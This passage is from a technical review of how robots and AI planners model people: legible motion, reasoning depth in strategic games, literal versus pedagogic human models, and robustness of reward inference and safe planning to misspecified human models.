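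To calculate both properties, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Each path has a cost, such as its length, and the cheapest path to the goal is the most predictable. Legibility depends on the opposite inference, from the path so far to the goal. Let V(x, G) be the cost of the cheapest path from point x to goal G. If the observer initially considers every goal equally likely, then after the robot has moved from S to Q she believes

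P(G | path so far) = exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G)) / Σ exp(V(S, G′) − V(Q, G′)), summing over all possible goals G′

This has the same form as the logit formula. The closer the robot gets to a goal, the more likely that goal seems to the observer. A path's legibility score is the average probability the observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on the early part of the movement.

Suppose two cups stand 10 cm apart, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right, 30 cm in front of a robot's hand. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, and each centimetre of movement carries a penalty of 1. If the hand moves straight towards the cup, the observer gives that cup a probability of only 63% after the hand has advanced 7.5 cm. If the hand has swung 5 cm to the right by that point, the probability is 89%. The curved path is more legible than the straight one, but it is less predictable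 and about 1 cm longer.

The planner finds the exaggerated curve by searching for the path with the highest legibility score, so nobody has to program the robot to exaggerate. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still measures legibility this way. Exaggeration can't help with the middle cup in a row of three, though, since a curve to either side suggests a different cup. The most legible path can also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect.

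Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction online with 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person. Each reached for one of two objects that were close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. They averaged 6.75 with the curved path and 5.73 with the straight one on a score that combines speed and accuracy, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. Other participants rated how well each movement matched the one they had imagined. The straight path got higher ratings for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. The overall effects were small.

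The result for HERB suggests that the planner's model of what people expected was wrong. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each described a different movement. One thought the robot's large hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object, another thought it could move only one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the object from above. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the particular person watching.

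### Crediting observers with too much inference

The legibility formula assumes that the observer will keep comparing the possible goals however strangely the robot moves. Suppose the hand swings 30 cm to the right instead of 5. It is farther from both cups than when it started, but much farther from the left-hand one, so the formula gives the right-hand cup a probability of over 99.9%. A real person would be more likely to think that the robot was broken or had some other goal. The formula can't represent this because its list of goals contains only the two cups. A planner that uses this misspecified model of the observer will therefore keep exaggerating its movements.

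In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a planner pursuing a higher legibility score can, in some cases, make its motion arbitrarily unpredictable. They therefore limit the cost of the path. To find the right limit, they made seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, with paths ranging from straight to extremely curved, and showed each to a different group. The 297 participants stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal. Performance improved as the limit rose to 40 units. Raising it further, up to 320, brought no improvement and no significant decline.

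The researchers noticed, however, that people who saw the most extreme curves either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end. They then showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked for a guess. Confidence, adjusted for wrong answers, was higher with the moderate curve than with either the straight path or the extreme curve. (The paper gives p = 0.45 for the comparison with the extreme curve, apparently a misprint, since the accompanying statistic implies a value below 0.05.) People who saw the extreme curve were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. A cost limit keeps the planner from making such movements, but Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it does not correct the model of the observer.

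A machine can also overestimate how much people will infer, and so tell them too little. Huang and colleagues had a simulated car teach people its priorities, such as how it trades safety against speed, by showing them examples of its driving. To choose the examples, the car needed a model of how people learn. In the simplest model, the learner rules out every set of priorities under which the observed driving would be anything less than the best. Such a learner needs very few examples because each one rules out so much, but real people can't reliably tell the best manoeuvre from one that is nearly as good.

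Huang and colleagues therefore tried several models of a less exact learner. These differed in whether an example ruled out a set of priorities or only made it less likely, and in how the learner judged whether two drives were similar. The researchers then tested how well people could anticipate the car in new situations. One of the models led to significantly better teaching than the exact model, but the others did about as well as the exact model. Knowing that people reason imperfectly does not help a planner much if it has the wrong account of how they do so.

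The choice of situations also mattered. A passenger learns little from watching a car on an empty motorway, because it keeps to its lane and the speed limit whatever its priorities are. Seeing it cut in front of another driver is more informative, but a person who sees only that may not expect the car to brake and merge behind when that is the better option. Combining the successful learner model with examples of every type of manoeuvre gave the best results.

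Robots can also reveal their intentions by means other than movement. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) describes alternatives such as lights, visual displays and gaze, and points out that existing methods often assume people will infer the robot's future motion from its current path.

### Guessing against language models

People playing a game against a machine have to judge how it reasons as well as what its goal is. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment in which 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three, with a target of two thirds of the average and a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students saw no results until the end.

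The students' average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, a significant difference (p = 0.004). In a group of three, each extra step of reasoning multiplies the best guess by 4/7, so the difference is less than half a step. But few students made such a small adjustment. Half guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points, while more than a third guessed higher, by an average of 7. The number who chose 0, the equilibrium, rose from 3 against people to 11 against the models. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2. A planner that lowered every predicted guess by six points would be wrong about most students, even though its predicted average would be correct.

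Barak and Costa-Gomes conclude that the strongest strategic reasoners accounted for much of the shift. They identified these students by three tests: choosing 0 in a two-player game (where it can't lose), responding correctly to known numbers, and making choices that fitted their own predictions of others. About 36% of this group chose 0 against the models, compared with 10% of the rest. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the overall shift, because the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066) and the paper gives the group's size as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

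Practice may also account for part of the shift, because the students always played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against people was the first game they played. Without that session, the difference between the averages falls to 4.1 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.153). The share of students choosing 0 still rises, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this increase is just short of significance.

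The 11 students who chose 0 against the models gave different reasons. Six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose 0 and share the prize. This is an odd reason to choose 0, because the players would also share the prize if they all chose 25 or 100. It also has little to do with depth of reasoning. A planner given only the guesses would classify all 11 students as deep reasoners.

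Both models chose 50. The students who chose 0 had therefore badly misjudged them, but the error didn't hurt their result, because any guess below 50 wins when both opponents choose 50. Most of the later models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested guessed far lower, so the same belief would be more accurate for them.

People may change their play even when the machine only advises their opponent. Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, ran a four-stage guessing game in which some players had an adviser built with ChatGPT and based on level-k theory. Players whose opponents had this adviser overestimated what the AI could do, and reasoned at higher levels as a result. How much the advice helped people's reasoning depended on their scores on the cognitive reflection test.

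People respond to human opponents in the same way. Barak and Costa-Gomes mention an earlier experiment in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates, and Alaoui and Penta also found that people adjust to how sophisticated they think an opponent is. But people have much less experience to draw on when judging how sophisticated a machine is.

### When the machine's presence changes the person

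Barak and Costa-Gomes warn that assumptions drawn from experiments with only human participants may fail when language models take part. If so, an AI planner could accurately model how people behave toward each other and still mispredict how they will behave toward it.

In the crossing example, a level-1 driver waits because she thinks the other car is as likely to cross as to wait. If she has heard that robot cars nearly always give way, and thinks there is a 95% chance that this one will, crossing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to her, so she crosses. She has the same payoffs, still takes one step of reasoning and still chooses perfectly, but her belief about the other car has changed. A robot whose model of humans comes from traffic between people predicts that she will wait, so it crosses too, and they collide.

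A designer can't predict from the guessing experiments which way people's behaviour will shift in a case like this. In the guessing game, expecting a machine to be highly rational and expecting it to cooperate can both lead to a guess of 0. At the crossing, a driver who expects cooperation may well cross, but expecting perfect rationality doesn't settle what to do, because the crossing has three equilibria. The experiments also measured only first impressions, and people's expectations may change once they see what the machine does.

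To correct this kind of error, the planner needs to observe how people respond to the machine itself, not collect more data on how they treat each other. Even these observations may go out of date if the machine's behaviour or reputation changes.

### How people judge robots that allow for them

Several studies have measured both how people felt about a robot and what they did. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work in which legible motion made people feel safer and more comfortable around robots and trust them more. A robot can also allow for people not going along with its plan.

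In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues tested this online with 69 people, who worked with a simulated robot to carry a table through a door. They could turn the table either way, but one way was better because it left the robot's sensor facing the door. The participants didn't know this, and the researchers included only people who initially preferred the other way. At each step, the table turned only if the person and the robot chose the same direction.

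One robot always insisted on turning the table in the better direction. A second estimated each person's *adaptability*, the probability that she would switch to the robot's direction after a disagreement. It pushed for the better direction at first but gave in to people who kept resisting. Participants rated it as more trustworthy than the robot that never gave in (p = 0.048), though they were no more satisfied with the collaboration. A third robot learned each person's preference by swapping roles with her. Of the people who worked with the third robot, 26% ended up turning the table in the better direction, compared with 57% of those who worked with the second.

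The participants' comments show how they explained a robot's behavior when they couldn't see the reason for it. Some of those who followed its lead guessed at a reason, such as that it might not be able to move backwards. People who resisted the inflexible robot were less charitable, and one called it "stubborn". Those who resisted the adaptive robot said it had understood which way they wanted to go. They may have trusted it because it gave in, rather than because they understood it any better. The study can't separate these explanations, because neither robot told people about its view of the door.

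An earlier version of the adaptive robot confused people because its model of them assumed that their choices depended only on the previous step. In 23% of cases in a pilot study with 30 people, the robot and the person kept switching directions, like pedestrians trying to pass each other on a narrow pavement. When the robot gave in just as the person switched to its direction, the person often went back to their original choice. The robot mistook this for following its lead and started insisting again. Some participants were strongly dissatisfied. For the main study, Nikolaidis and colleagues had the robot consider the last three steps, which let it recognise that the person was returning to their own preference.

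Christie and Losey at Virginia Tech took a more cautious approach in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*. Their drone plans for the worst moves a person could make, within limits set by the designer. Without those limits, the drone might do nothing but keep away from people. In the experiment, 24 people walked around a room collecting Lego blocks and building a tower while the drone circled the same room. They spent five minutes with this drone and five with one that used an existing planning method, without knowing which was which.

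People rated the new drone as significantly safer and more attentive to where they were. It also came within half a metre of them significantly less often (the paper calls this a "collision", even without contact) and completed at least as many laps. The existing method also treats the encounter as a game and solves a simplified version of it, so the experiment doesn't compare a cautious human model with a trusting one. The improvement may come mostly from better calculation.

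Participants also tended to find the new drone more predictable, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). The researchers asked only whether its movements seemed predictable. To test whether people understood the drone better, they would have had to stop it partway and ask where it was going next, much as Dragan and Srinivasa did with their videos.

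## Whether it is safer to assume shallow or deep reasoning

A robot that can't tell how deeply someone is reasoning has to assume a depth, and its designers would like to know which wrong assumption does less harm. Milli and Dragan (2019) ask this in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* about robots that learn a goal by watching a person. A *literal* human only pursues her goal, while a *pedagogic* human also chooses actions that teach the robot what the goal is. Teaching takes an extra step of reasoning, because she has to consider how the robot will interpret her actions.

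### Walking on the grass

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot may walk on the pavement but must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person walk to her destination by one of two equally good routes. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes the grass route half the time, while a pedagogic human always takes it, to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

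Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. A *literal robot*, which assumes that she is literal, calculates

P(forbidden | pavement) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

A *pedagogic robot* assumes that the human is pedagogic, so it is certain that grass is forbidden, because otherwise she would have walked on it. This conclusion is too strong if the human is literal, and the literal robot's conclusion is too weak if she is pedagogic.

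To put a price on these errors, suppose the robot then has an errand of its own. A shortcut across the grass is worth 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, and the pavement is worth 0. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot values the shortcut at 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 and takes it. The pedagogic robot stays on the pavement. If grass is allowed half the time, the average payoffs are:

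| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 1.5 |
| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |

### The proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, allowing for ties, in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff. Write U(H, R) for that payoff, and define the players in turn:

H₀ = the literal human

R₀ = the literal robot, which best responds to H₀

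H₁ = the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does

R₁ = the pedagogic robot, which best responds to H₁

H₁ doesn't have to be a best response, so she can make mistakes, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse. The claim is that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality uses one premise.

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) | R₁ is a best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with her |
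| U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) | H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does |
| U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁) | R₀ is a best response to H₀, so no other robot does better with her |

(The paper defines the human's improvement only for levels above 0, but the proof also requires it at level 0.) The same argument works for any two neighbouring levels in the sequence.

The literal robot's worst result is U(H₀, R₀). The pedagogic robot's worst result is U(H₀, R₁), which is never higher than U(H₀, R₀). A designer who cares only about the worst case, and knows that every human is either literal or pedagogic, should therefore choose the literal robot.

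### What the ranking leaves open

Milli and Dragan conclude that misspecification is worse in one direction than in the other, but the two mismatched pairs they compare differ in the human as well as the robot. A designer chooses only the robot, and so needs to compare robots facing the same human. The theorem doesn't make that comparison, so it doesn't show which mistake has the larger planning loss. In the errand example, the loss is 0.5 for wrongly assuming that the human is literal and 0.25 for wrongly assuming that she is pedagogic.

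The gap can be much wider. Payoffs of 10, 5, 4 and 3 satisfy the ranking, and with them, wrongly assuming a literal human lowers the payoff from 10 to 5, while wrongly assuming a pedagogic one lowers it from 4 to 3. The pedagogic robot then does better on average if more than one human in six is pedagogic.

The middle inequality also depends on shared payoffs, because it requires that what helps the human helps the robot. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player favours rock, and a program always plays paper against her. She can do better by switching to scissors, but the program then loses. A program that expects the switch plays rock, which beats scissors and ties with rock, so the deeper assumption has the better worst case here.

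At the narrow crossing, mistaking a level-2 driver for a level-1 driver reduced the robot's payoff by 100, while the reverse mistake reduced it by 10. The first mistake would still be worse if both sides received the sum of their payoffs. The theorem assumes that a human who reasons more deeply than the robot understands the robot correctly. That assumption fails here, since the level-2 driver wrongly expects the robot to wait, and it may fail elsewhere because people often misjudge machines.

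It also gives no guarantee about people who reason even more deeply. Someone who has learned to teach a pedagogic robot does at least as well with that robot as H₁ does, but a literal robot might learn nothing from her signals or draw the wrong conclusions from them.

### People who tried to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 online participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles. Participants earned 10 points for reaching the goal, and each point was worth two cents. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions.

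One group earned points only for their own moves. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would watch their moves and apply the lessons on a different grid, and that the learner's points would count towards the teacher's bonus. People in the teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

The robots had to work out from each person's moves which of the eight reward functions she had. Both started by considering all eight equally likely and updated after every move. The literal robot used quantal response as its human model. The pedagogic robot assumed a human who also responds noisily, but to an altered reward:

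reward for a move = points + κ × rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function

where κ sets how much she cares about teaching. Its parameters were the ones that Ho and colleagues had found to match people's demonstrations best.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot guessed significantly less accurately with the non-teaching group than the literal robot did with the teaching group. The pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. The pedagogic assumption therefore brought no benefit with these people, but the experiment doesn't show that it does harm. When Milli and Dragan simulated humans who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, so the real teachers must have behaved differently from the model.

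They were also teaching under unusual conditions. They believed the learner was a person, and they never saw its guesses, so they couldn't notice and correct misunderstandings.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had not taught. They fitted both models to each person separately, and the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of the group. Among the people who had not been asked to teach, the literal model fitted better for 89.7%. When the simulated population was 70% pedagogic and 30% literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

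In another version, each person follows the pedagogic model with probability α on every move and the literal model otherwise. The best single value for the whole teaching group was α = 0.5. Even α = 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either model alone, probably because people made a few moves that are nearly impossible under one of the pure models. The pedagogic robot was 97% accurate with simulated humans who all had α = 0.5, but 90% accurate when each had the value estimated for a real participant, so differences between people reduced accuracy more than everyone being halfway between the two models did.

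The mixtures explain a drop of about ten percentage points. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, but with real teachers it did not, so people must have departed from the model in other ways that the analysis didn't identify. Milli and Dragan consider these unknown departures the best reason to prefer a literal robot. The evidence for that comes from one task, though, and the theorem doesn't cover humans who fit neither description.

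### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate human model, the mixture model. This predicted the teaching group's moves much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward function did not improve. They use a small example to show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals.

Suppose that a person has goal A or goal B, which the robot considers equally likely, and takes one of three actions. The data contain nine observations:

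| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The accurate model matches these frequencies exactly, so for goal B it gives action 2 a probability of 1/3 and action 3 a probability of 2/3. The distorted model swaps those two numbers and is otherwise the same. Given the goals, the probability of all nine actions is

accurate model: (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ = 0.0033

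distorted model: (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ = 0.0008

The accurate model therefore predicts the actions four times as well. To infer the goals, the robot has to reason from actions to goals. Under both models, action 1 always means goal A and action 3 always means goal B, so only the three cases of action 2 are in doubt. One of them came from goal A and two from goal B. The accurate model gives each goal a probability of 1/2, while the distorted model gives A 1/3 and B 2/3. The probability of getting all the goals right is

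accurate model: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125

distorted model: 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148

(The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many for the distorted model, which would reverse the result.)

This example depends on the robot's wrong starting belief. Goal B is twice as common as goal A in the data, but the robot considers them equally likely, and the distorted model's error happens to offset this mistake. If the robot started with the correct probabilities, 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, the accurate model would score 0.148 and the distorted one 0.128.

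Even when the starting beliefs are right, an imperfect model of people can be bad for predicting their behaviour but good for drawing inferences from it, or the reverse. A model that is wrong about which foot people set off with predicts their behaviour badly, but this error doesn't affect inferences about whether they may walk on the grass. Another model could be right about their feet but wrong about how often people avoid grass that they may walk on, which would make those inferences less reliable.

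### The case for pedagogic robots

When people do teach, a literal robot misses much of what they tell it. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a person and a robot cooking together. Only the person knows the recipe, and she can't or won't say what it is. Their *pragmatic* robot, like Milli and Dragan's pedagogic one, assumes that she chooses her actions to be informative.

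In one case, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. Someone who wanted salad and was trying to be clear would have added it, so the pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions doesn't reach that conclusion.

The table gives the share of successful meals when there are four possible recipes.

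| Human's precision (λ) | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

In both columns, the robot has the right model of its partner. The table therefore shows how much a team can gain if the human teaches and the robot knows it, which is a lot unless the human is very noisy. It includes neither mismatched pair, so it doesn't show which mistake is safer.

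Fisac and colleagues also point out that a signal can have more than one consistent meaning. If a person has a red and a blue button, pressing blue could ask for the blue object, or for the red one if both the person and the robot expect that. The first convention seems more natural, but a pragmatic robot that adopts a different convention from its user's will confidently misread her.

The newest argument for pragmatic robots replies directly to Milli and Dragan. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) argues that a literal robot can leave people unable to correct it. In the paper's example, a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A literal human who wants A puts her block at the side, and one who wants B is equally likely to choose either place.

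Let b be the probability that the robot gives shape A at the start. If the person puts her block at the side, the literal robot's belief in A becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the same calculation that took the robot from 1/2 to 2/3 in the grass example. When b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and also completes B. Either way, she can't get shape A, even if the robot considers her perfectly precise.

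The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, because that signals B more clearly. So it takes a block at the side to mean A, however unlikely it initially thought A was. A pedagogic human can therefore get either shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that this makes pragmatic robots more responsive to people "regardless of modeling accuracy". They didn't test the robot with literal humans, but the results follow from the example. Suppose that 10% of people want shape A and that the robot knows this. The share who get the shape they want is:

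| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 90% | 100% |
| Literal human | 90% | 55% |

The literal robot always builds B, which is what 90% of people want. The pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape for half of the literal humans who want B, because they happen to put their block at the side. Wrongly assuming a pedagogic human lowers the share of people who get the shape they want by 35 percentage points, while wrongly assuming a literal one lowers it by 10. If 25% of people wanted A, the reductions would be 12.5 and 25 points, so which mistake is worse can depend on how common each goal is.

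The reply is stronger when the robot's starting belief is wrong. Suppose the robot thinks 10% of people want shape A, but half of them do. The literal robot still always builds B, so it fails half the time with either type of human. The pragmatic robot never fails with pedagogic humans and fails a quarter of the time with literal ones. Milli and Dragan's theorem assumes the robot is mistaken only about how the human chooses. If its starting belief is wrong too, the literal robot is no longer a best response to the literal human, and it can lose its worst-case advantage.

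The pragmatic robot's confidence is justified only if people notice very small advantages. If the starting belief is 10% and a person who wants B expects a robot with a precision of 1, putting the block on top instead of at the side gains that person only 0.2 points on average, while a perfect result is worth 2. Many people would probably overlook a difference that small, and the robot would then mistake a careless placement for a deliberate signal.

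### How wrong the inferred goal can be

Real people don't exactly match the formula for either a literal or a pedagogic human, so a robot that assumes either one will have a somewhat wrong model of them. Several papers study how much this error distorts the goals that the robot infers.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases, such as optimism or short-sightedness. A robot that treated their mistakes as random could end up with worse beliefs about their goals than it started with. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one, and the robot concludes that she prefers the small one. A robot that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong often did much better than one that treated the mistakes as random.

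A robot that models a bias correctly can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of priorities, drivers who looked seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their priorities were, so the robot learned almost nothing from them. It learned about as much from drivers who looked only three steps ahead as it would have from ruling out two of the four sets.

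In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a tiny error in the human model can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward function when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. For any human model and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as they like but still produces such an error. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recording, which they consider unlikely in practice.

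The reassurance is an upper limit on the error:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's real and predicted choices in the situations they meet. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The limit holds under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once raising the reward has started to make an action less popular, raising it further must not make the action popular again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, so a designer can't assume it holds.

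The researchers also tested the idea with ten people playing a game in which they landed a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed skilled play would infer the wrong position for the pad. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players and blended more and more of it into the robot's human model. The error in the inferred position fell as the human model improved, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model caused a large mistake. But the robot had to infer only one number, and its human model was adjusted towards one that the researchers already had.

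Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test. Under one of their standards, an inferred reward function is correct only if it ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true one. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), replaces this yes-or-no test with a measure of how much the rankings differ. It criticises the distance that Hong and colleagues use, because under that distance a reward function with very small values is close to its negative, even though the two rank everything in reverse order.

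By this standard, quantal response tolerates any error in λ. A robot that sets λ to twice its true value infers rewards half as large, which still rank everything correctly. This result assumes a single λ for every situation, but Zhu and colleagues found that people's precision varies from game to game.

But a tiny error in the discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay) can lead to a badly wrong reward function. Suppose that a move earns a reward of 9,000 and the next step a reward of −10,000. If rewards lose 10% of their value with each step, the two cancel out. A robot that assumes this rate can add such pairs to its inferred reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts. If the true rate is 9%, each pair is worth 9,000 − 9,100 = −100, which may outweigh everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about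 how actions affect the world.

These are worst cases over all conceivable reward functions, and Skalse and Abate suggest that considering fewer reward functions might avoid some of them. When Hong and colleagues simulated people with the wrong discount rate, the only unknown was the value of reaching the goal, which may be why they found only modest errors.

The tolerance for a wrong λ doesn't extend to a wrong depth of reasoning. A literal robot paired with a pedagogic human has the wrong model of why she acts, and no value of λ corrects that. In Milli and Dragan's theorem, the assumption that the human's teaching helps the literal robot protects it, however far her behaviour is from the robot's model.

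The tolerance also does not extend to planning. At the crossing, a robot that knew the driver's payoffs exactly still caused collisions because it had overestimated λ. A robot that learns what people want and then acts around them uses its human model for both tasks, so a value of λ that lets it infer the right goals can still lead to a dangerous plan.

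## Planning when the model of people is in doubt

A planner can start with several human models and use each person's behaviour to choose between them, or it can keep one model and watch for signs that the model is failing. Roboticists have tried both, and some have also varied how deeply the robot itself reasons.

### Inferring depth and noise

Suppose the robot considers several types of person, each with a depth k and a precision λ, and gives each type a probability b(k, λ). When it sees a person take action h, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

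new b(k, λ) = P(h | k, λ) · b(k, λ) / Σ P(h | k′, λ′) · b(k′, λ′), summing over all types

The quantal level-k model supplies P(h | k, λ), the probability that a person of that type would do h.

Suppose the robot meets the same driver at the narrow crossing every morning. At first it considers four types of driver equally likely, and each time it sees her wait.

| Driver's type | Chance that she waits | Robot's belief after one wait | After four waits |
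|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, λ = 0.04 | 86% | 34% | 35% |
| Level 1, λ = 0.1 | 99% | 39% | 63% |
| Level 2, λ = 0.04 | 40% | 16% | 2% |
| Level 2, λ = 0.1 | 27% | 11% | under 1% |

One wait raises the probability of level 1 from 50% to 73% but leaves the two values of λ equally likely. The robot then predicts a 77% chance that the driver will wait the next morning, but it needs 91% to cross. After four waits in a row, the prediction is 93% and the robot crosses. This may be too soon, because a level-1 driver with a λ of 0.04 waits four times in a row 54% of the time, and crossing in front of her loses 5.6 on average.

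The calculation also assumes her type stays the same from one morning to the next. Zhu and colleagues found that people's precision varies from game to game, so a λ learned at one crossing may be wrong at another.

### A car that tests the driver

Tian and colleagues' anytime planner makes this kind of update while a car is merging. It considers levels up to 2 and λ values of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and assumes the driver's type won't change during the merge.

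A car that only watches may learn very little. As long as it stays in its own lane, cautious and aggressive drivers both carry on as before. If it edges towards the driver's lane, a cautious driver is more likely to brake. A planner that worked through everything it might observe later would discover such probing moves by itself, because the information would improve its later choices. But this takes too long to compute on the road. The anytime planner compares fixed sequences of actions instead, and adds a bonus for what each action is expected to reveal:

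information gain = H(b) − expected H(b after the driver's reaction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit when two driver types are equally likely and zero when the type is certain. If edging over makes a level-1 driver brake 90% of the time and a level-2 driver 20% of the time, then for a car that starts with even odds, edging over lowers the expected entropy from 1 bit to 0.6, a gain of 0.4. Staying in its lane provides no information about the driver's type. The bonus shrinks as the car becomes more certain, so the car stops probing once it is fairly sure of the other driver's type.

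The planner simulates many possible futures and can stop at any moment with the best plan found so far, which is why it is called "anytime". It discards any plan whose total predicted risk of collision over the next four seconds exceeds 5%. But it calculates this risk from its beliefs about the driver, so the limit may not protect her if none of the types resembles her.

In simulations, the probing car merged faster than an otherwise identical car that only watched. Both nearly always succeeded, so probing saved time without clearly making the merge safer.

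Ten people then drove against the planners in a simulator, with three runs for each planner. The two cars that inferred the driver's type were safer than the one that assumed she would always follow. The probing car earned less reward in its first few steps because of the probing, but it then completed the merge more efficiently. It identified about 60% of the participants as level 1, and a λ of 0.8 matched most of them best.

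These labels may not measure how people reasoned. Level 1 means cautious driving in this planner, so someone who always drives cautiously will look like level 1 even if she never thinks about what the other car expects. Tian and colleagues also note that the estimate of λ depends on the reward function the car assumed. The labels may be good enough for planning a merge, but they are poor evidence of how the same person would reason elsewhere.

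### When a low λ means that the model is failing

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use the same parameter, λ, for a different purpose. In their example, a small drone flies across a room where someone is walking. The drone's model predicts that she will take the most direct route to a known destination, with some noise. They treat a low λ as a sign that the model is predicting her badly, whatever the reason, although it would normally mean that she is careless. If she walks around spilled coffee that the drone doesn't know about, she is behaving sensibly, but the drone should still stop relying on its forecast.

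In a simple example, she can step one metre forward, back, left or right, and her destination is far ahead. A sideways step is worth 1 less to her than a forward step, and a backward step is worth 2 less. The drone initially gives equal probability to two values of λ, 10 and 0.05. If λ is 10, she steps forward practically every time, and if it is 0.05, she goes in each direction about a quarter of the time.

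After she takes five steps forward, the drone assigns a probability of 99.9% to λ = 10 and predicts a 0.04% chance that she will step left. If she then steps left, the probability of λ = 10 falls to 13%, and the predicted chance of another step left rises to 22%. The drone rejects any plan with a predicted collision risk above 1%, so it now has to leave room on every side of her, which it can do without any information about the coffee.

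The real system uses about ten values of λ. Given a short list of possible destinations, it can infer λ and her destination together. It also gives old observations less weight over time, so a long walk in a straight line doesn't permanently raise its confidence.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them alongside a simulated drone. They compared their method with two others that kept λ fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

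| Situation | Result of adjusting λ |
|---|---|
| The drone's model is complete | No clear advantage in safety or speed |
| The person avoids a spill that the drone doesn't know about | Greater distance from the person than either fixed drone, and a faster flight |
| The person walks to a destination that isn't on the drone's list | Similar distances, but several seconds faster than either fixed drone |

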